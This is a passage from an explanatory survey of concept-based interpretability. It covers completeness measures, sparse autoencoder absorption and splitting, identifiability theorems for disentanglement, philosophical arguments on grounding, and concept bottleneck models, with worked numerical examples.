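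To compare the measures, they built one explanation from the model's own final-layer weights, which is perfect by construction, and another from random directions and importances. SURF's sums matched the model's top class for 100% of images with the perfect explanation and 1.3% with the random one. Their adaptation of the completeness score, which uses a trained function g, matched it for 9% with the perfect explanation and 97.6% with the random one.

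The 97.6% is further evidence that a trained map can use meaningless concepts. Completeness is defined by the best possible g, and a linear g would reproduce the model's outputs here, provided that the classes' weight vectors are linearly independent. Training must have failed to find this g in the 9% case, so a low measured completeness may reflect poor training of g instead of poor concepts.

### Reconstruction and the model's behaviour

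Training concepts to reconstruct the activations doesn't ensure completeness either. Suppose each activation consists of two independent numbers, the first equally likely to be 10 or −10 and the second equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the model's answer depends only on the sign of the second. PCA would keep the first number, which preserves about 99% of the variance but gives a completeness of 0. A concept that keeps the second number instead has a completeness of 1, although it preserves only about 1% of the variance. Yeh and colleagues prove that PCA maximises a version of completeness under certain conditions, including that the upper layers preserve distances, but they call these conditions extremely stringent.

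Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found the same conflict in image classifiers when they compared their method with ICE and CRAFT. Those two methods approximate the matrix A of activations, with one row per image, by a non-negative product UWᵀ. The columns of W are the concepts, and U records how strongly each one is present in each image. Both methods minimise only the reconstruction error. When CRAFT's reconstructions were passed through the upper layers, the model correctly classified only 40% of the images in the class "train", compared with all of the originals.

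FACE adds a term for the model's predictions and minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p‖q)

where p and q are the class probabilities computed from the original and the reconstructed activations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), is 0 when they are equal and increases as they diverge. For one network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ICE had a reconstruction error of 0.296 and a divergence of 0.359. FACE had a larger error, 0.497, but a smaller divergence, 0.220.

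Unlike completeness, the divergence is measured against the model's own predictions and covers every class. Bhusal and colleagues also cite Pinsker's inequality, which guarantees that the total difference in class probabilities, Σ|p − q|, is at most √(2KL). At a divergence of 0.220 this limit is 0.66, which still allows a third of the probability to move to other classes. The new term doesn't help with grounding, because the loss depends only on the product UWᵀ, so any other non-negative factors with the same product would score equally well. Bhusal and colleagues report no human study and acknowledge that the effect on interpretability is unexplored.

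Bhusal and colleagues also removed concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell. FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484, where a higher score means a faster fall. Kumar and Ahuja consider such tests unreliable because setting a concept's value to zero may not remove the concept cleanly and can produce activations unlike those of any real image. The network's behaviour on such activations is unpredictable.

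One comparison used SURF to test seven extraction methods on photographs of objects, with five concepts per class. One of its measures is half of Σ|p − q|, the share of probability that an explanation assigns to the wrong classes. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, 0.195. HU-MCD gave the model's top class for 99.7% of images but had an error of 0.384, so agreement on the top class can hide large differences in the probabilities.

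The completeness-based method had an error of 0.882, almost the same as the 0.883 for random concepts and importances. But Yeh and colleagues trained their concepts for use with a learned g, and ConceptSHAP values are shares of a completeness score, not weights for a sum. The poor result may therefore be due as much to the change of decoder as to the concepts.

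## Sparse autoencoders: few concepts at a time, and the problem of overlap

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted a few non-overlapping concepts to describe each input. The sparse autoencoder, a common tool for extracting concepts from language models, learns a dictionary of thousands of candidate concepts and is trained to use only a few of them for any one input. The dictionary is larger than the number of neurons because a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes single neurons to respond to several unrelated things.

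### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers represents a token as a vector of activations, a. From this vector, the encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes m concept values:

hᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·a + cᵢ)

The decoder then reconstructs the activations as a weighted sum of dictionary entries:

â = b + Σ hᵢdᵢ

Each entry dᵢ is a direction in the space of activations. The weights wᵢ and the constant cᵢ determine when concept i is active, while dᵢ determines what it adds to the reconstruction.

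Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖a − â‖² together with a penalty on active concepts, often λΣhᵢ. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this penalty rewards smaller values even when the same concepts stay active. TopK avoids this problem by keeping only the k largest values. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more active concepts than a simple one.

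*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) tests whether the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions by replacing a with â and measuring how the model's loss changes. It treats whether people can understand the concepts as a separate question.

### Two meanings of "few"

The penalty limits how many concepts are active for one token, but it doesn't keep the dictionary small. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) uses one penalty for active values and another for using a dictionary entry at all.

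Description length combines the two in a single quantity. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a token's activations to a friend who already has the decoder. For every active concept, the message must identify the dictionary entry and give its value. With L₀ active concepts, a dictionary of D entries and B bits per value, the length is at most about

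L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

Suppose each value takes 7 bits. Fifty active entries from a dictionary of 16,384 take 50 × (7 + 14) = 1,050 bits. Forty entries from a dictionary of 1,048,576 take 40 × (7 + 20) = 1,080 bits. The larger dictionary uses ten fewer concepts, but the description is longer because identifying each concept takes 20 bits instead of 14. The description would be shorter only if it used 38 or fewer concepts.

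For a sparse autoencoder on the language model GPT-2, with 65 active entries out of 25,000, Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits, though this comparison favors the autoencoder because it reproduces only 93% of their variance. The other extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that one entry is always enough. The published figure for this case is 13,993 bits, which seems to be a mistake. Identifying the entry takes 1,999 bits, and the 7 bits for its value should be added, but the published figure is 1,999 multiplied by 7. The correct total is 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405, so the conclusion holds.

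They also trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest ones learned entries resembling whole digits from the dataset, and the densest learned small fragments. An autoencoder in between gave the shortest description, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The researchers judged the strokes to be more interpretable, but they based this on their own inspection of the entries.

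Short descriptions don't guarantee grounding, because describing the four coloured shapes takes 2 bits whether the two concepts are shape (S) and colour (C) or C and (S xor C).

Ayonrinde and colleagues also require what they call independent additivity, which means that a person can understand each concept separately and combine the explanations by adding them up. They don't count the information needed to send the decoder, because it becomes negligible when shared among enough tokens. This is reasonable for a computer, but a person has to learn what the decoder's entries mean and may want to read only a dozen explanations.

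### Choosing concepts for one task

One way to reduce what a person must learn is to keep only the entries that a particular task needs. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start with a trained sparse autoencoder and a "teacher", an ordinary classifier whose answers the selected concepts should reproduce. Their method, AnyBottle, adds one concept at a time:

1. Fit a weighted sum of the concepts selected so far to the teacher's outputs, and call the remaining error R.
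2. Take the inputs with the largest errors and find the parts of them that matter to the teacher but not to the current selection.
3. Shortlist the concepts that are active in those parts.
4. Add the concept with the highest score ‖cⱼᵀR‖/‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists concept j's values for all inputs. A high score means that the concept varies with the error.

The process stops when accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or no longer improves. A final round of training repeatedly cuts off the list of concepts at a random point, so that the classifier learns to work from only the first few. It can then stop adding concepts as soon as it is confident. The classifier needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

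On a collection of news articles, AnyBottle selected about 94 concepts and classified 90.4% of the articles correctly, the same as a linear classifier using 31,477 concepts. On sentences from medical abstracts, it reached 76.0% accuracy with 100 concepts, compared with 73.6% for the classifier using 25,893. It needed more concepts for photographs of skin lesions, where it took 135 to reach even 90% of its own final accuracy. AnyBottle chooses concepts greedily, which doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. Across six image datasets, it selected 145 concepts on average and fell 0.4 percentage points short of the teacher's accuracy. A version that chose concepts at random used 231 and fell 2.1 points short. That gap is small enough to suggest that many concepts can substitute for one another.

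The selection depends entirely on the teacher. If the dictionary contained S xor C, a teacher trained to recognise that grouping would lead AnyBottle to choose it, even though it has no name. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that the method will also reproduce a teacher's mistaken shortcuts, but they expect a person to notice these more easily in a short list.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often contain finer versions of the concepts in smaller ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. One entry responds to tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this split a problem in itself, since both entries are easy to recognise and the distinction may be useful.

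Sparsity can also favour unwanted splits. Suppose that "has feathers" and "has a beak" each apply to 10% of photographs. Two entries can represent them, with an average of 0.2 active per photograph. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider an alternative with three entries, of which at most one is active at a time. Here these would be "feathers and beak", "feathers without beak" and "beak without feathers". This lowers the average number of active entries if the two properties ever occur together.

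Description length is more selective about splitting. If the properties were independent, the two ordinary concepts would take 0.94 bits per photograph and the three split ones 0.95, so splitting would not shorten the description. If the properties occurred together in 9% of photographs, the split version would take only 0.60 bits. This compresses the data sensibly, but it replaces two ordinary concepts with three combinations.

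Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular directions of length 1. The natural description of the token "short" activates both entries, with a total activation of 2. But the autoencoder can also learn a single entry that points in the combined direction, and leave "starts with S" inactive for this word. The combined vector has length √2, so the total activation falls to about 1.41 with no loss in reconstruction. A penalty on either the number or the size of active values therefore favours the single combined entry. The "starts with S" entry then appears to represent all words starting with S, but doesn't activate for "short".

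Chanin and colleagues showed this with four artificial concepts, one active for 25% of inputs and the others for 5% each. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one of the rarer concepts occurred only together with the common one, the rarer concept's entry absorbed the common concept's direction.

They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One entry seemed to detect tokens starting with S but stayed inactive for "short", and an entry for variants of that word was active instead. Removing the "short" entry strongly affected the model's ability to give the first letter. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of that entry, removing the rest had no significant effect. The information about the letter had evidently moved into the entry for the word.

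To measure how often this happens, they trained a linear classifier to recognise first letters from the activations. They counted a case as absorption if the classifier recognised the letter, every entry for that letter was inactive, and a single other entry pointing partly in the letter's direction had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every sparse autoencoder they tested, and larger, sparser dictionaries had more of it. They chose the thresholds by inspection and tested only spelling, but they think the measure is more likely to undercount absorption than to overcount it.

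This is a serious problem for grounding by example. The strongest examples of the "starts with S" entry all start with S, so someone who looks at them will give the entry that name and have no reason to suspect an exception.

### Measuring and reducing overlap

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame both problems on penalties that treat each input separately. They add a penalty calculated over a whole batch. For an entry and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary, they take the square root of each entry's summed squared activations over the batch and add the two results. They multiply this total by the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, or by 0 if the cosine is negative.

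Suppose a batch contains 25 tokens that start with S, and 5 of them are "short". Without absorption, the square roots add up to √25 + √5 = 7.24. With absorption, the general entry is active for 20 tokens and the combined entry has an activation of √2 for 5, so the sum rises to √20 + √10 = 7.63. The ordinary penalty is instead lower with absorption, because the activations add up to 27.1 rather than 30. The cosine factor further discourages absorption, because it is 0 for perpendicular directions and ½ for the absorbed pair. Jin and colleagues' proof that their penalty discourages absorption depends on a condition, which held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked.

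They compared four designs on Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 dictionary entries and five training runs. OrtSAE directly penalises similar directions. Matryoshka requires small subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by themselves, so general concepts leave fewer gaps for specific ones to fill.

| Design | Absorption rate | Entries per first letter | Average similarity to nearest entry | Preservation of the model's output | Description score |
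|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.962 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 | 0.960 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 | 0.962 | 0.930 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 0.963 | 0.931 |

C2R reduced absorption by about two thirds compared with BatchTopK, on which it is based. Its advantage over OrtSAE was no larger than the variation between training runs. Matryoshka had the least absorption. Jin and colleagues set it aside because it preserves the model's behaviour less well, but in these runs it was worse by only about 0.003. The description score, which measures how well a written description predicts when a concept is active, hardly changed, so it evidently did not reflect a large difference in how many exceptions the concepts had.

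Averages over a dictionary can also hide problems in the entries that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) list five criteria for a good dictionary: one concept per entry, one entry per concept, complete coverage, no unused entries, and few active entries per input. They keep the last separate because a dictionary could match entries to concepts perfectly and still activate a thousand entries on a single input.

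Zhang and Wang examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders and ranked the entries by dominance, an entry's average share of the total activation. A language model then tried to rank three texts by how strongly each entry would respond, using only a written description of the entry. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. Zhang and Wang interpret the gap as hidden polysemanticity, meaning that dominant entries are more likely to mix several concepts. The gap is small and absent in two of the seven designs, and a poor description could lower the score even if an entry doesn't mix concepts. But an experiment with known artificial concepts, which needed no language model as a judge, also suggested that dominant entries are more likely to mix them.

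The evidence for redundancy is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted two entries as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7. In the median autoencoder, the most dominant quarter of entries had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average entry. In one example, one entry was active for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, and a reader would take them for separate concepts. But adding either direction to the model's activations changed its output in almost the same way, so the model seems to use them as one concept.

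The amount of duplication also depends on the design. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares autoencoders with about 32 active entries per token on Pythia-160M, a small language model. A basic design with a penalty on activations had 247 duplicates, TopK had 15, and Matryoshka had practically none. MP-SAE, the design with the most accurate reconstruction, had 874 duplicates.

### Dogs and poodles

Duplicate concepts are wasteful, but ordinary vocabulary contains some overlap. Every poodle is a dog, so the two concepts cannot be independent. If 20% of photographs show dogs and 5% show poodles, the concepts share about 0.12 bits of information, and a rule of strict independence would not allow both. A rule that no two concepts can be active together would allow "poodle" only alongside something like "dog other than a poodle", for which English has no ordinary word. Optimizing for sparsity also favors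 this split, because it has an average of 0.20 active concepts per photograph instead of 0.25.

A strong enough penalty can eliminate the specific concepts instead. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when a single entry for "fruit" gives a lower total of penalty and error than separate entries for apple, banana and pear. Suppose k kinds of fruit are present. Separate entries incur a penalty of λk and no error. A shared entry incurs a penalty of only λ, but leaves an error of α² for each kind, where α is the size of the part that distinguishes it from the others. The shared entry therefore has the lower total when λ > α²k/(k − 1), which is 1.5α² for three fruits. They call this absorption too, although here the general concept replaces the specific ones.

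There is still a good case for making concepts orthogonal, or giving them perpendicular directions. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.7, adding one unit of the first also raises the reading along the second by 0.7, so adjusting one concept changes the other. Concept whitening, a method for image classifiers, goes further by transforming the activations so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable, then rotating the axes to line up with labelled concepts. Each axis can then have its own name, and no axis can be predicted from a weighted sum of the others.

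"Dog" and "poodle" are correlated, so they cannot both be axes in such a system. If "dog" keeps its axis, the nearest uncorrelated replacement for "poodle" is "poodle" minus a quarter of "dog". Its value is 0.75 for poodles, −0.25 for other dogs and 0 for everything else. This measures how a dog differs from the average dog, which is useful but is not what people mean by "poodle". The difficulty comes from requiring the concepts' values to be uncorrelated as well as their directions to be perpendicular. Perpendicular directions alone are less restrictive. In the artificial example of Chanin and colleagues, the general and specific concepts had perpendicular directions even though one occurred only with the other.

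The alternative is to build the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, look for pairs of entries in which the specific one is active only when the general one is, and add a condition on how the two contribute to the reconstruction, because they argue that the first condition isn't enough. They report that their design finds many more hierarchical pairs than earlier ones and performs competitively on standard benchmarks. A hierarchy lets "dog" stay active for poodles, so its name needs no hidden exception. But it also requires an additional active concept, and a person who wants to understand "poodle" must also know where it belongs in the tree.

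Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that hierarchies also give shorter descriptions. Someone describing a photograph can first state whether there is a dog and, only if there is one, whether it is a poodle. With the percentages above, this takes 0.884 bits per photograph, compared with 0.896 for separate entries for "poodle" and "other dog". But the saving comes from the way the message is written. Someone using the separate entries could first state whether there is a poodle and, only if there isn't, whether there is another dog, which also takes 0.884 bits. When both messages use the relationship between the concepts, description length is no reason to prefer "dog" to "dog other than a poodle".

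## Why unlabelled data cannot settle what a concept means

A sparse autoencoder is trained without concept labels, so whether it learns "dog" or "dog other than a poodle" depends on its penalties. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no amount of unlabelled data can replace built-in biases such as these penalties.

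Disentanglement is the property that each learned variable responds to at most one generative factor, such as an object's position or colour. One theorem about disentanglement concerns two or more continuous factors that vary independently. It shows that infinitely many alternative sets of variables could have produced exactly the same data, with each variable in these sets depending on all the original factors.

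### Two sets of factors for the same pictures

Suppose a program draws pictures of a disc from two numbers, z₁ for its horizontal position and z₂ for its brightness. Both are independent standard Gaussians, meaning that they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The variables u and v each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. But moving the disc by one unit of z₁ without changing its brightness changes both u and v by about 0.71.

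A second program could start from u and v, calculate z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (v − u)/√2, and draw the same disc. The two programs produce any given picture equally often. The pictures alone therefore don't determine which program drew them, and no variables learned from them can be disentangled with respect to both programs. Rotating the variables by 10 or 30 degrees would give further alternative programs.

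The proof extends this to other distributions by replacing each factor's value with the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotating, and converting back. The new variables have the original distribution, but each depends on all of the old ones. The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no concepts, although replacing "square" with "square xor red" in the four coloured shapes has the same effect.

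Locatello and colleagues accept that learning without labels may still work. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. The bias has to single out one solution, and that solution has to match how the data arose.

### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested six existing variants of the variational autoencoder, whose training pushes the codes towards independent standard Gaussians. They trained each variant on seven image datasets with known factors, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which determine random choices in training such as the network's starting values. This produced more than 12,000 models.

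They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement. The mutual information gap, for example, takes the two learned variables that contain the most information about a factor and measures the difference between the amounts they contain. A model that had learned u and v from the disc pictures would have a gap of 0, because u and v are equally informative about position.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. This is expected if many solutions fit about equally well and the one a model learns depends on chance, although the theorem doesn't predict the size of the effect. The researchers fixed the range of penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with more tuning.

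Tuning is difficult without labels, however, because all six scores require information about the true factors. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models. The researchers also tried reusing the settings that had scored best on a different dataset. The resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in about 59% of trials, compared with 81% when the settings came from the same dataset. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that even with known factors, the scores do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

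### Assumptions that single out one solution

A problem is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one solution, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the variables. One way to achieve this is to assume that the factors are not Gaussian. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the possible points fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The rotated coordinates u and v are not independent, because v must be 0 whenever u is at its maximum. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds the original axes by looking for the rotation that makes the coordinates independent.

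The theorem also covers uniform factors, but the alternatives it gives for them are nonlinear mixtures rather than rotations. ICA excludes these mixtures by assuming that the observed data are a linear function of the factors. This assumption is implausible for pixels but more reasonable for a trained network's activations, so Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) apply ICA to activations in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*. They show that it recovers the factors up to order and scale if the factors are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the activations are an invertible linear function of them, which requires exactly as many factors as activations.

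Factors are often correlated, as height and weight are. Leemann and colleagues prove that correlated factors are still identifiable if each one affects different pixels, provided that the network responds only to changes the factors can cause. A weaker condition allows effects to share pixels but requires them to be orthogonal, which is not enough on its own to identify the factors. In their example, the left and right halves of a sky each have their own factor, with effects (1, 0) and (0, 1). These effects are orthogonal, but so are brightening the whole sky, (1, 1), and increasing the contrast between its halves, (1, −1). The relative strengths of the effects must vary between images to exclude such alternatives.

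In tests on artificial images, each criterion recovered the factors perfectly when its conditions held and failed when they did not. Results were less clear for a trained classifier, where even the best method was far from perfect. With no added correlation between the factors, ICA scored 0.65 out of 1 and the separate-pixels criterion scored 0.37. Under the strongest correlation, ICA scored 0.41 and the separate-pixels criterion scored 0.44. The best choice therefore depends on how strongly the factors are correlated.

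### Data that single out one solution

Extra information about the data can also rule out the rotation. Suppose there is a second collection of disc pictures in which z₁ has variance 4. In that collection, u and v have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, whereas z₁ and z₂ are independent in both collections. The collection a picture belongs to is an example of an auxiliary variable, and knowing it for each picture is therefore enough to exclude u and v.

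A weak label can do the same. If someone supplies pairs of pictures and guarantees that only one factor differs within each pair, without saying which, u and v fail because both change whenever the disc moves. In an intervention, an experimenter changes a factor directly. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) cites a series of identifiability results for interventions, including some where the changed factors are unknown.

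Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, use filtered datasets instead. They define a simple concept as a direction in an underlying space, so each image has a value for it, such as how red an object is. One dataset contains images of all kinds, and others favour images with particular values of one or more concepts. The filtering is imprecise, with Gaussian noise.

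A case with one concept shows why this helps. Suppose that the noise has variance 1 and that two datasets favour redness values of 2 and 5. The filters multiply an image's original frequency by amounts proportional to exp(−(t − 2)²/2) and exp(−(t − 5)²/2). The logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies in the second and first datasets is therefore

−(t − 5)²/2 + (t − 2)²/2 + constant = 3t + another constant

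The original frequency cancels out, so t can be recovered up to scale and shift without knowing how the images arose. Rajendran and colleagues prove that the same result holds for n concepts, typically with n + 2 datasets, including the unfiltered one. Recovering five concepts would take about seven datasets, even if 1,000 factors had produced the images. Earlier approaches, which try to recover all the factors, would need about 1,000 datasets. In simulations with two to four concepts, the average correlation between recovered and true values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

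The theorem requires varied filters, including, for any two concepts, one that uses the first without the second, but it doesn't require labels showing which concepts each filter used. The filters still determine which concepts the method recovers. If someone filtered for an unnamed property that met the other assumptions, the method would recover it just as well as redness.

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, rely on class labels and drop the assumption that concepts are directions. In their example, sharks are predators with sleek bodies, turtles have shells, and both live in the ocean. Comparing the two classes separates what is unique to sharks from what they share with turtles, but separating "predator" from "sleek body" requires other classes that have one without the other. With enough variety among the classes, all the concepts that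 depend on class are identifiable up to order and a separate transformation of each concept's scale. The proof assumes that concepts are independent within a class and favours solutions with few connections between classes and concepts. Its guarantees can still apply to some concepts when the classes are not varied enough to identify the rest.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same concepts twice?

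Even when a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is fixed, the same activation vector can have more than one set of concept values. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and at most two may be active at once. The activation vector (2, 1) can be written as either 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) or 1 × (1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that larger dictionaries can have this problem too, so two training runs may learn the same dictionary but differ in which concepts are active.

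They also prove that two runs nearly agree, up to order and sign, if the reconstruction error is small, the entries active for any one input or pair of inputs are close to perpendicular as a group, and the entries occur in varied combinations. Agreement between runs is a weaker goal than finding the "true" concepts, but researchers can measure it in real models, where nobody knows the true concepts.

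Nelson and colleagues matched the dictionaries from separate runs and calculated the overlap in active entries, which is the share of entries active in either run that were active in both. On artificial data with randomly chosen concepts, overlap was 0.11 for TopK and 0.997 for their most elaborate design. That nearly perfect result did not carry over to activations from the language model Pythia-160M, where the design scored 0.38, slightly below TopK's 0.40. The best result there, 0.63, came from a simpler change that allowed concept values to be negative. The researchers suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

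### From an identified variable to a name

Even when a method identifies variables perfectly from unlabelled data, the data don't show which human concept each variable represents. If the method recovers ten variables in an unknown order, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to assign ten names to them. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) treats naming as a separate step. It learns which variable matches which human concept, then fits a regression for each pair to convert the variable's values into the concept's. In its basic setting, it assumes that the human concepts correspond one to one to the true causal variables. An extension allows a concept to depend on a group of variables.

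Much of what grounding is supposed to establish is that the factors that generate the data match concepts people have. The temperature of a camera's sensor is a generative factor because it affects the graininess of a photograph, but most viewers have no concept for its effect. People also have many concepts, such as "poodle", that are not independent factors. Sometimes people have names for two different sets of factors that could describe the same data. A program can place a disc by its horizontal and vertical coordinates or by its distance and direction from the centre, and the pictures alone don't show which it used.

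Leemann and colleagues faced the naming problem when they extracted 30 concepts from a bird classifier. One concept had high values for white birds and low values for black ones, and they interpreted it by matching it to the human annotation "primary color: white". If no annotation had matched, the concept would have had no name, even if the conditions for identifiability held.

The language-model experiment by Nelson and colleagues also suggests that concepts that are more stable across runs are not necessarily closer to human ones. Overlap between runs ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 across four designs, but accuracy at recovering concepts that people had specified in advance stayed between 0.906 and 0.909. Grounding therefore requires something beyond stability, such as concept alignment, a correspondence between a machine's concepts and a person's that preserves what the names mean.

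### Putnam's permutations

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words in several works, starting with *Realism and Reason* (1977). In a world containing only a furry cat named Tom and a cherry, "Tom is furry" is true. If "Tom" instead refers to the cherry, and "furry" applies only to the cherry, the sentence is still true. The same method works for any number of things. A permutation reassigns each thing to another, and applying it to the meanings of all names and predicates at once keeps every true sentence true. The truth of the sentences therefore cannot determine what the words refer to.

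PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* reports that Putnam did not accept that reference is so indeterminate. He presented this conclusion as an absurd consequence of metaphysical realism, according to which even an ideal theory of the world could be false.

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues has the same structure. If we replace z₁ and z₂ with u and v and adjust the drawing program to compensate, the factors change but every picture stays the same. The philosopher Jody Azzouni notes that Putnam's "theoretical constraints", usually a set of sentences with fixed truth values, do little by themselves to fix reference. Requiring learned variables to be independent is a similar constraint, because it concerns only how the variables relate to each other.

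David Lewis argued in *Putnam's Paradox* that the argument fails because some groupings of things are more natural than others, and words refer to natural groupings where possible. In machine learning, a preference for natural groupings would be an inductive bias. The relations within a network may also limit how its parts could be reinterpreted. As evidence for this, Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, studied networks that classify handwritten digits and predicted the positions of input neurons from the network's connections, with an R² of up to 0.844, where 1 would be perfect. However, these relations don't give a user names for the parts.

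The analogy with Putnam ends when a person supplies labels. If someone labels the disc pictures by position, the labels fit z₁ and not u. Machine learning researchers can assume that this person knows what "position" means, whereas Putnam's argument applies to that person's words too. The theorem also leaves open only which encoder training should produce, since anyone can check what a given encoder computes by running it on new pictures.

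### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them. He gave the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes Harnad's question as the problem of how an AI system's representations could have meaning independently of people's interpretations.

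*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that in Harnad's proposed solution, sensory input first produces analogue representations, which the system reduces to representations of categories. These give meaning to a basic set of symbols, which can be combined to give meaning to the rest. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. *Language Writ Large* (2024) calls learning through perception direct grounding and learning through description indirect grounding. Researchers still disagree about the problem itself. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls it ill-posed and cites Luc Steels, who declared it solved in the title of a paper.

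The dictionary resembles a set of unlabelled concepts because, in both, the relations among symbols don't show a newcomer what any of them means. But Harnad was asking about meaning for the system, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted meaning for a person. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) repeats Harnad's point that the symbols in a book mean nothing to the book. This isn't a problem for an explanation, which only has to mean something to its reader. Solving Harnad's problem would not be enough for that reader, because a group made up of blue squares and red circles can be tied to perception and still have no name.

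## Concept bottleneck models: meaning supplied by labels

One way to ensure that a concept has a name is to choose the name before training. Annotators mark which training examples have the named property, and the network learns to predict their marks. A concept bottleneck model predicts these labelled concepts from the input, then predicts the final label from the concepts. This is the most direct proposal for grounding, because the annotators' labels define each concept.

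In 2009, before the design had its current name, researchers used it to recognise faces and identify animals, but networks that predicted the answer directly from the image soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with a simple way to convert an ordinary network. An engineer resizes one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and adds a loss that trains each neuron to match its concept's label.

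### Training and correcting the model

The model's prediction is g(h(x)), where the encoder h computes k concept values and the predictor g computes the label from them. Each training example needs an input, a final label y and k concept labels. Let L_C measure the errors in the concepts and L_Y the errors in the final label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- **Independent:** h learns to predict the concept labels, and g learns to predict y from the annotators' concept labels. Only at test time does g receive the encoder's values.
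- **Sequential:** h learns as before, and g then learns to predict y from the encoder's values.
- **Joint:** h and g learn together by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where λ sets the importance of the concept labels.

As λ approaches 0, joint training turns into ordinary training. As λ grows, it approaches sequential training.

A person can correct a concept while using the model. If a radiologist sees that what the model marked as a bone spur is a flaw in the X-ray, she can change that concept's value and let g recompute the prediction. She can also check whether the prediction would change if there were no bone spur. The result describes only the model, because changing a value in the network doesn't show what would happen if the knee itself changed.

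Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis severity in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as joint space narrowing. The second was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square) | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
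| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

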